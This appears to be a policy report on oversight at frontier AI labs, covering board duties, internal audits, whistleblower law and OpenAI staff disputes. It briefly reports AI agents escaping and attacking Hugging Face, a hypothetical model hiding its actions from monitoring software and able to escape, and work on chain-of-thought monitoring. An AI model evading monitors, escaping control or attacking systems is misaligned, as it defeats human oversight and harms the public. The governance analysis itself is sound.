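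To write a convincing complaint, shareholders also need to know what the directors knew. Delaware has passed a law that restricts investors' access to internal documents, and in February 2026 the state's Supreme Court was still considering whether it was constitutional. Claims that survive these obstacles can lead to large settlements. Meta's case over the misuse of Facebook users' data settled for $190 million, and the drug distributor Cencora's case over suspicious opioid shipments settled for $111 million.

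An ownership threshold already keeps nearly all of SpaceX's shareholders from suing its directors. Texas law also presumes that directors act in good faith, and a shareholder who can sue has to show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

### A claim against an AI developer

Suppose a lab released the model from the failed biological weapons test, and someone used it in an attack. A shareholder who sued the directors would first have to persuade a judge that AI safety is as critical to the company as food safety was to Blue Bell. This seems fairly easy to show for OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell little except AI and describe its dangers in their own publications. It would be harder for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

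The shareholder might also have to show that the company broke a law. The lack of a relevant law helped SolarWinds' directors, and a lab can release a dangerous model legally. But California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A chief executive who ignored the framework's threshold could make the company break that law, which would strengthen the claim against the directors.

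Proving bad faith would be the hardest part. Alphabet's risk committee met only once in 2025, but even that might be enough to show that the board had tried. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has much clearer duties and has formally asked for delays. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level safety committee, like the one leading labs promised in a White House accord in September 2026. Such a committee could improve oversight, and it would also give directors a better defence if oversight failed.

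A claim that directors ignored warnings could be stronger after a first serious incident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its directors may have known nothing about the agents' earlier escapes, but they certainly knew afterwards. If a similar attack followed and the minutes showed that they had barely discussed the first one, their position would resemble that of Boeing's board between the two crashes. OpenAI did start a review under the committee's oversight, which would count in the directors' favour.

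The shareholder would also need to show that the company had lost money. Boeing's shareholders could point to grounded aircraft and cancelled orders. If an AI model mainly harmed people outside the company while the developer's sales kept rising, the company would have few losses to recover through a derivative suit, so oversight law would do little to protect the public.

### The benefit corporation's duty

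Delaware law also requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic or OpenAI Group, to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy this duty if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved the decision. OpenAI's directors must still follow the stricter mission-only rule on safety and security issues.

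The public can't sue to enforce the balancing duty, even though the duty exists partly for its benefit. Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows only shareholders to sue, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they must own at least 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, 2 per cent of OpenAI Group was worth about $10 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large holders could have sued easily. At Anthropic's valuation of about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 2 per cent would have been worth about $40 billion. But because Anthropic is now listed, a shareholder with $2 million of stock can bring the same claim, and many of its employees probably hold that much. The listing made it much easier for shareholders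 to sue Anthropic's directors, though it also gave the founders extra votes.

The claim would still be very hard to win, because the statute gives directors so much discretion. A hedge fund with $2 million of shares could also bring the same claim to accuse the directors of caring too much about safety and too little about profit. The duty is therefore mainly useful as a defence for a cautious board, which can show a judge that the law required it to consider people other than shareholders.

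### How a finding travels to the board

A director can act in good faith on bad information, so how test results reach directors matters more than these legal duties do. In the hypothetical case, the tester first reports to her own team, whose head may decide that the test was flawed and ask for another. A second test can be good science, but a week before release it can use up all the remaining time.

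The result should then go to an internal safety group. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are employees chosen by management. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and can ask for deeper testing before it makes a recommendation. The project's own staff usually write the summaries that the group reads. If a summary describes the tester's result as "inconclusive", the group may never learn how serious it was.

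Anthropic gives a similar job to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy in force until February 2026, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. The officer therefore had more power than OpenAI's advisers, who can only recommend. But Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, is also an Anthropic founder and has billions of dollars of its shares. With so much money at stake, he is poorly placed to check the other founders.

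The chief executive can then reject the recommendation or decide that the review doesn't apply to this model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described something like the second case in her testimony about Sam Altman and the company's lawyers.

Directors come last in the release process. Anthropic's earlier policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to send their decision and the underlying report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release went ahead. The rule was useful because directors could read the evidence while there was still time to object, but it didn't require their approval. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it relies on management's briefings to know when it should.

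Bad news can also fail to get past staff much lower in the company, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, and no board committee could have made up for that. When a result does reach the safety group, a simple improvement would be to send the original test report to the board committee and the chief executive at the same time. Executives couldn't then soften it before directors saw it, though directors would need someone to help them understand it.

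### Auditors inside the company

One proposal is to give the board an internal audit team, which works inside the company but reports directly to the board. Such teams are already standard at banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to set one up at a lab. A chief audit executive would propose a yearly plan for the board to approve, and the team could then examine three kinds of control.

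| Level | What auditors would examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, reliability of safeguards | Fast | High | High |
| Systems | Access to unreleased models, monitoring, theft protection, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, how concerns reach leaders, board oversight | Slowly | Low | Low |

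The ratings seem plausible, but they are the judgments of Gomez and colleagues, who had no audits of this kind to measure. Governance audits look like good value, and they are the kind most likely to reveal that an executive had overridden a failed test. But a company can have excellent procedures on paper and poor controls in practice. The paper cites Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks but still failed to fix known weaknesses before a huge data breach in 2017. A board that bought only the cheap audits could be wrongly confident that the company's controls work.

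Employees who work as auditors understand the systems and can read secret material without taking it out of the building, but they may end up checking controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent but knows less about the company and creates a greater security risk. The paper favours a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when necessary. It cites METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, in which METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and saw little of the sensitive evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR had to take much of what Anthropic told it on trust.

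Most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so a lab could release three between annual audits. They recommend annual audits as a minimum, extra audits after serious incidents, and continuous automated checks. Even their rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is too long to settle a dispute a week before launch unless the board postpones the launch until the review is finished.

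Auditors would also need more than policies and organisation charts. The most useful evidence includes staff interviews, incident records, test results and system logs. Leaked test results and logs could help an attacker, so the company could let only a few auditors see the most sensitive files, and only for a short time. The board should approve these limits, because management could otherwise use them to keep auditors away from records the board needs.

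None of the five labs is publicly known to have an internal audit team that covers AI safety in this way. Alphabet, Meta and the newly listed Anthropic probably have ordinary internal auditors for their accounts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone of their choice responsible for assuring the board that they are handling the most serious risks adequately. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether the labs followed their own safety frameworks.

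## What may lab staff report, to whom, and with what legal protection?

As long as nobody checks whether labs follow their safety frameworks, the public depends on employees to report violations. In California, where most of the big American labs are based, the law generally protects an employee who reports lawbreaking to her superiors or to the government. It protects far fewer people who report a danger when no law has been broken, and neither of the main Californian statutes covers reports to journalists. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation.

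### The parts of a whistleblower law

Some whistleblower laws cover only employees, which leaves out freelance testers and the staff of outside evaluation firms. Others include contractors, former staff and job applicants.

Legal protection depends as much on what a person reports as on their job. Many laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, and fewer also protect reports of serious danger to the public.

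Legal protection may also depend on who receives the report. An employee who is protected when writing to a regulator may not be protected when emailing the same facts to a newspaper. A short list of permitted recipients helps keep secrets safe, but it leaves the employee with no other protected way to report if those recipients do nothing.

Whistleblowers usually need a reasonable belief in what they report to get legal protection, even if they turn out to be wrong. A belief is reasonable if another person with the same information and training could share it. Good faith is a looser standard that requires only honesty, even if the evidence is weak.

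Remedies can include lost pay, damages or reinstatement, but whether an employee gets them often depends on who has the burden of proof. An employer can nearly always name another reason for a dismissal. Under many laws, the employee therefore has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

| Law | People covered | Protected content | Recipients | Belief required | Main remedies |
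|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of any law or regulation | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues with power to investigate | Reasonable cause | Damages, reinstatement, penalties |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, breaches of SB 53's rules for developers | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues with power to investigate | Reasonable cause | Court orders and legal fees, with no mention of damages |
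| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channel, national authorities, AI Office, the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds | Vary by country, but the employer must justify its action |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and some other wrongs | Employer, listed regulators, others in limited cases | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest | Compensation without a cap |
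| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, dangers the company handled badly | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues with power to investigate | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California's two laws

Labor Code 1102.5 covers employees in every industry. The Institute for Law & AI calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier labs, but notes that it doesn't protect an employee who reports a serious danger unless the danger involves a breach of a law or regulation.

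SB 53, a 2025 act on frontier AI, narrowed this gap in two ways. First, it gave labs new legal duties. Large developers must now comply with their own published safety frameworks, and they may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. If a chief executive ignores a failed test that the framework says should delay a release, any Californian employee who reports it, including an engineer with no safety role, is probably protected by section 1102.5. The statute's text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), expressly preserves that right for staff whom SB 53's own whistleblower section doesn't cover.

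Second, since January 2026 SB 53 has protected some employees who report a danger even if the lab has broken no law. They must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with the federal bill, finds it unclear who fits this description. It surely includes someone who tests models for biological weapons risks, but it may or may not include an engineer who builds training software and happens to notice something alarming.

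The danger also has to come from a catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

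The Institute for Law & AI tested an earlier draft with the example of a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, which the draft didn't cover. The final text doesn't cover it either, because conventional explosives aren't on its list of weapons. However, the definition covers the "use" of a model as well as its release, so an employee can report a danger from a model that never leaves the company.

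SB 53 protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, but a company's most useful overseers may not have that authority. Zico Kolter, whose committee can halt OpenAI's releases, isn't a director of the company that employs the staff, and Anthropic's trustees have no authority over employees. An employee who wrote to either would be relying on a broad reading of the statute.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the reporter every month and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report. The board therefore gets information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's summary. The statute refers to the disclosures themselves, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands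 Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, describes what the directors receive as summaries. A company that sent only summaries could make the concerns sound less serious.

The channel has weaknesses. If only fifteen people know about a failed test, the company may be able to work out who reported it. The quarterly report to directors can also arrive long after a release. And an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 bans retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee whose worry is honest but poorly supported therefore has no protection under SB 53 if the company identifies her.

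Lawyers disagree about what a dismissed employee could win under SB 53's whistleblower section. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that a covered employee can seek damages, but the section lists only legal fees and court orders. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two whistleblower lawyers criticise the omission of damages because few workers can afford to lose their livelihoods. SB 53 leaves other legal claims open, so a dismissed employee could also sue for wrongful termination, though the outcome would be less certain.

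A judge can order a company to stop retaliating before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. A researcher who wants to keep working on a dangerous model's safeguards might value returning to work in a month more than receiving money in three years.

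Reports to the attorney general stay out of public records, but the state may pass them to the governor, legislators or the federal government. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised report each year. That should give the first official indication of how often lab staff use the law.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn about through work. Article 87 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, extends this protection to breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit that supervises general-purpose models, had opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. For more than eight months, people could report a breach of the act through this channel, but the directive did not protect them unless the same conduct also broke another law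 it covered.

The directive is broader than either Californian law in several ways. It covers contractors, suppliers' staff and people who help a whistleblower, and it lets them go to an authority without first telling the company. They can go public if earlier reports produced no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, a court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its actions.

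The EU whistleblower directive protects a report only if it concerns a breach of the rules or conduct that defeats their purpose. The AI Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so it is unclear how far they apply to a model that a lab uses only internally. Geography also limits the protection. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but she would struggle to use Irish or German employment law to challenge a dismissal in California.

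Google DeepMind has staff in London, where Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law and only one person is at risk. Any part of an agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure is void.

However, the danger must have happened, be happening or be "likely" to happen. In *Kraus v Penna*, an employment appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. On that reading, a researcher who thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster may have no protection, although most people would want to hear from her. She would also find it hard to choose an outside recipient. British law makes it easier to report to regulators on an official list, but Britain has no dedicated AI regulator to list.

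### Secrecy agreements and trade secrets

A company can use secrecy agreements to discourage reports without dismissing anyone. American courts usually enforce contracts, including broad promises of secrecy. They sometimes make exceptions for whistleblowers, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee deciding whether to speak can't count on this.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, and from using a contract to block reports that section 1102.5 protects. The ban covers only reports to the recipients listed in the statutes, so a promise not to talk to journalists can still be enforceable. Bloomberg Government's article overstates the ban by describing it as covering agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

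The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a stronger tool in Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from impeding a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for imposing an agreement that impedes such contact, even if the agreement never silenced anyone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. The paper also cites a finding by the US Government Accountability Office that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

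Rule 21F-17 protects only communication about securities law. It would help an employee who thinks her company misled investors about a model's safety, but not one whose company told investors the truth about a model she considers dangerous. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff at listed companies such as Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta from retaliation for reporting securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules.

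Federal law gives immunity to a person who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger under SB 53 that breaks no law therefore lacks that immunity. If her employer sued her over secrets in her report, a court would have to decide whether the lawsuit was illegal retaliation. She could avoid much of this risk by describing the danger without attaching code or the prompts that reveal it.

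### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House) would protect whistleblowers nationwide, and it isn't limited to frontier developers or to staff with safety roles. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, as MeriTalk reported.

The federal bill would protect reports of breaches of federal law during AI development or use, and of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. It would also protect reports that a company hasn't responded properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Gantt's example is an employee who knows that a chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes. SB 53 would probably not count this as a catastrophic risk, but the federal bill could protect her report.

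In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to its wording on inadequate responses, which would require an employee to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company that held a few meetings could claim it had responded appropriately. This criticism is convincing because safety disputes inside labs are usually about whether the safeguards are good enough.

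Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Under the current text, a researcher who reported only a breach of California's rules on safety frameworks would get no federal protection. In California she could rely on 1102.5, so this gap would leave researchers most exposed in states with weak whistleblower laws.

Gitau and colleagues' most important complaint is that the bill covers a company's employees and independent contractors, while outside evaluators usually work for a separate organisation that has an agreement with the lab. They would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point out that Congress and the courts have already widened other federal laws, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, to cover contractors' staff.

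Other gaps involve pressures that are unusually strong at AI labs. Much of an employee's pay can be in shares that she can sell only when the company allows it, and the bill doesn't expressly treat the loss of those shares as retaliation. It also doesn't mention visas, so an employee from abroad may fear losing the right to stay in the country. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't provide for a quick court order while the case continues. Sayidali and colleagues make several of the same criticisms, but they helped write the longer analysis, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

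The bill was still pending in early November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which one senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still arguing in November over what to add to the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

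If neither route succeeds before the new Congress begins in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, which will change who runs the committees that consider it. The bill could still pass, since it has several Democratic sponsors.

### The rival text

In June 2026, two House members released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included its own whistleblower protections. One of them, Jay Obernolte, also led the House version of Grassley's bill. Sayidali and colleagues say that, "to an extent", the draft protects reports made inside and outside the company and keeps retaliation claims out of forced arbitration. They still consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

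Grassley's bill would mainly add federal rights for whistleblowers, whereas the draft would also have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that most of the draft later went into eleven bills, and that its safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's account of that act covers safety plans, incident reports and outside review, but doesn't mention whistleblowers.

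The FRONTIER Act could weaken California's protections even if it left SB 53's whistleblower section unchanged. As introduced, it would block state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If California could no longer require a lab to follow its own framework, an employee who reported that the lab had ignored it would no longer be reporting a breach of state law. A revision that Representative Lori Trahan described on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte, her co-author, hadn't yet agreed to her changes.

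### Employers' objections

Whistleblower protection is less controversial than most AI regulation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that even some industry figures who usually oppose regulation have accepted it. But employers can still reasonably object to how lawmakers write these laws.

A protected report could expose valuable or dangerous information. The federal bill would allow reports to any member of Congress, and a legislator's office may be a poor place to keep details of a lab's defences. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers could protect only reports to a designated office that can handle secrets. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but whistleblowers would then depend on one office, which might be short of staff or reluctant to embarrass the government.

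Employers can also complain that the standards are vague. SB 53 requires a company to tell covered employees about their rights under the law, but doesn't make clear which employees are covered. The simplest solution is to notify everyone, as Greenberg Traurig seems to assume in its summary of the law. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is harder to deal with. Gitau and colleagues reply that courts have three decades of experience applying it in cases about federal employees. That experience should help with a leaking chemical tank, but probably less with a model whose dangers experts dispute.

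A company may also fear that an underperforming employee will file a report to avoid dismissal. Under SB 53, once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a heavy burden, though a company with good records of her performance should be able to meet it. The law also allows discipline for unrelated conduct.

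### A dangerous model, but no broken law

Suppose a safety researcher at a Californian lab tests a model that the lab uses only internally. In her test, the model hides some of its actions from the software that monitors it. She believes it could escape, attack hospital computers and seriously injure hundreds of people. Her managers disagree and keep using the model. The lab has followed its safety framework and told the truth about its safeguards.

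Labor Code 1102.5 doesn't protect her, because she has no breach of the law to report. SB 53 probably does. Her job is to assess this kind of risk, the harm she fears is large enough to qualify, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. She can warn her manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority, but SB 53 won't protect her if she talks to a reporter.

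She could lose that protection if the facts were slightly different. If she expected $400 million in damage and no serious injuries, the danger would be too small. If she worked on the company's website and had found the problem by accident, she might not be a covered employee. But if the model hid its actions during ordinary work, outside any test, the lab might have to report this to the state as a critical safety incident. If the lab failed to do so, she could also report that breach of the law under 1102.5.

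If the researcher worked in the lab's Dublin office, the EU directive would protect her if she had reasonable grounds to think the lab had breached the AI Act or its purpose, even if she was wrong. It would probably not protect her if she knew there was no such breach. In London, she could report a danger to the hospital patients without pointing to any illegal act, but she might have to show that the harm was more likely than not.

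The federal bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that the lab had failed to respond appropriately. But her managers could say that they had considered her warning and found the existing controls adequate. Rule 21F-17 wouldn't help her, since the lab hasn't misled its investors.

### The same warning from a contractor

If the researcher is a freelance contractor, SB 53 doesn't protect her, because it covers only employees. An earlier draft included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final act doesn't. California defines employment broadly, so a court might decide that someone the lab calls a contractor is legally an employee. Without such a ruling, the lab could end her contract, and SB 53's limits on secrecy agreements wouldn't apply to her.

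European law would treat an independent contractor at a lab much as it treats an employee, but she would still need a breach to report. British law protects agency staff and many freelancers who do the work themselves, but usually not someone who runs an independent business with the lab as a client. The proposed US federal act would cover independent contractors, so it would make the biggest difference to them.

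It would do much less for her if she worked for an evaluation firm that tests the model under an agreement with the lab. She would be neither an employee nor a contractor of the lab. Her firm may also hesitate to support her, because it needs the lab's permission to test the next model. If the lab responded to her warning by ending the firm's access, neither California's laws nor the federal bill would clearly treat that as retaliation.

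## What has happened to lab staff who raised concerns?

Most public disputes over how frontier labs treat staff who raise concerns have involved OpenAI. In 2024 the main dispute was about exit agreements under which departing employees could have lost their shares. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Fewer such disputes have become public at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, possibly because those labs treat critics better or because their staff say less.

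### Shares in exchange for silence

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay. For some people, this was most of what they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign the agreement when he left OpenAI in April. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, and said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The New York Times put the equity at about $1.7 million. His public comments were among the first signs that the agreements existed.

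Altman apologised soon after the Vox report. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained it. He may not have noticed the provision when he signed, but he was still responsible for the documents. OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

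Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the agreements could still have kept people quiet for years. An employee deciding whether to speak would have known about the threat but not whether OpenAI would carry it out. Counting the people a company has punished therefore misses much of the pressure on its staff.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has used such terms. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. It said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

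That month The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. Terms like these could breach the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers even if OpenAI never enforced them. OpenAI replied that its policies upheld employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit terms. The SEC isn't publicly known to have penalised the company over the complaint.

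### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

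Aschenbrenner gave his version on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with some directors after a serious security incident. The company gave him a formal warning. Months later it fired him over a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the sensitive part first and that colleagues often sought outside feedback this way. He also said the company told him the security memo was a major reason it had fired him instead of warning him again.

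OpenAI said it didn't dismiss Aschenbrenner over the concerns he had raised internally and with the board, and it disputed his description of its security. A company can reasonably forbid staff to send internal planning documents to outsiders, and Aschenbrenner agrees that he sent one. The important question is whether OpenAI would have fired someone who had sent the same document but had never written to the board. The only evidence on that is his own account, and nobody has published the records that could confirm it.

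Staff also had reason to doubt that they could speak safely to the board's investigators. According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that the review of Altman's 2023 dismissal gave employees no way to share information with investigators confidentially. An employee who wanted to support the former directors' account would have risked management finding out.

### The four demands of "A Right to Warn"

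Thirteen current and former lab employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles.

Companies would stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not retaliate by withholding vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would let staff discuss risks in public as long as the staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

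OpenAI had largely conceded the first demand two weeks earlier. California's SB 53 now meets part of the second by requiring an anonymous internal channel, but it doesn't require companies to involve an independent expert organisation. The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed and the company's secrets can be made public. An employee who misjudged that could help a competitor or an attacker. But without some last resort, a company could keep a serious warning from getting out by ignoring it.

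### Where staff can report now

In summer 2024, OpenAI told US senators about an "integrity line" that staff could use anonymously at any hour. It published its policy on raising concerns that October. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute added that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit terms. This finding is more than a year old, and other companies may have published their policies since.

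| Channel | Who receives the report | Independent of management? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's integrity line | The company | No |
| Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety framework, as described in its policy until February 2026 | The Responsible Scaling Officer, a founder | No |
| Accounting complaints at listed companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic | The board's audit committee | Partly |
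| SB 53's anonymous channel at large developers | The company, with reports to officers and directors at least quarterly | Partly |
| California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office | A public authority | Yes |

The first four channels all begin inside the company. Listed companies must let staff send anonymous complaints about accounting and auditing to the directors who oversee the accounts. That requirement doesn't cover concerns about a failed weapons test, so a researcher who raised one would depend on those directors choosing to take an interest.

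A published policy also can't show whether staff trust it. Scorecards like the institute's record whether a policy exists and what it promises, but it's hard to use them to distinguish a company whose staff have few worries from one whose staff have given up on the hotline. An anonymous staff survey could distinguish the two if enough people answered and the researchers reported how many had refused.

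In 2024, a nonprofit now called the AI Whistleblower Initiative launched Third Opinion, a service that lets lab staff put questions to independent experts before making a formal report, without revealing confidential information. The answers could help an employee find out whether her concern is reasonable, as most whistleblower laws require it to be. But she might hesitate to use the service if her employer treated any unapproved conversation with an outsider as a breach of trust.

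### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes while working on a problem. The three argued that this reasoning gives people a rare chance to see how an AI agent makes decisions and to catch it misbehaving.

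In summer 2026, staff at several labs discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He discussed it with a director and a senior executive, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

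Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, so Korbak had an official reason to talk to him. They talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the story "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. In late September its security staff asked several employees, including the three researchers, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving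 confidential information to The Information.

About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said about it |
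|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It hadn't approved Signal, but the app wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, which implied that he had leaked secrets | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal | It hadn't approved Signal, but the app wasn't the only reason |
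| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

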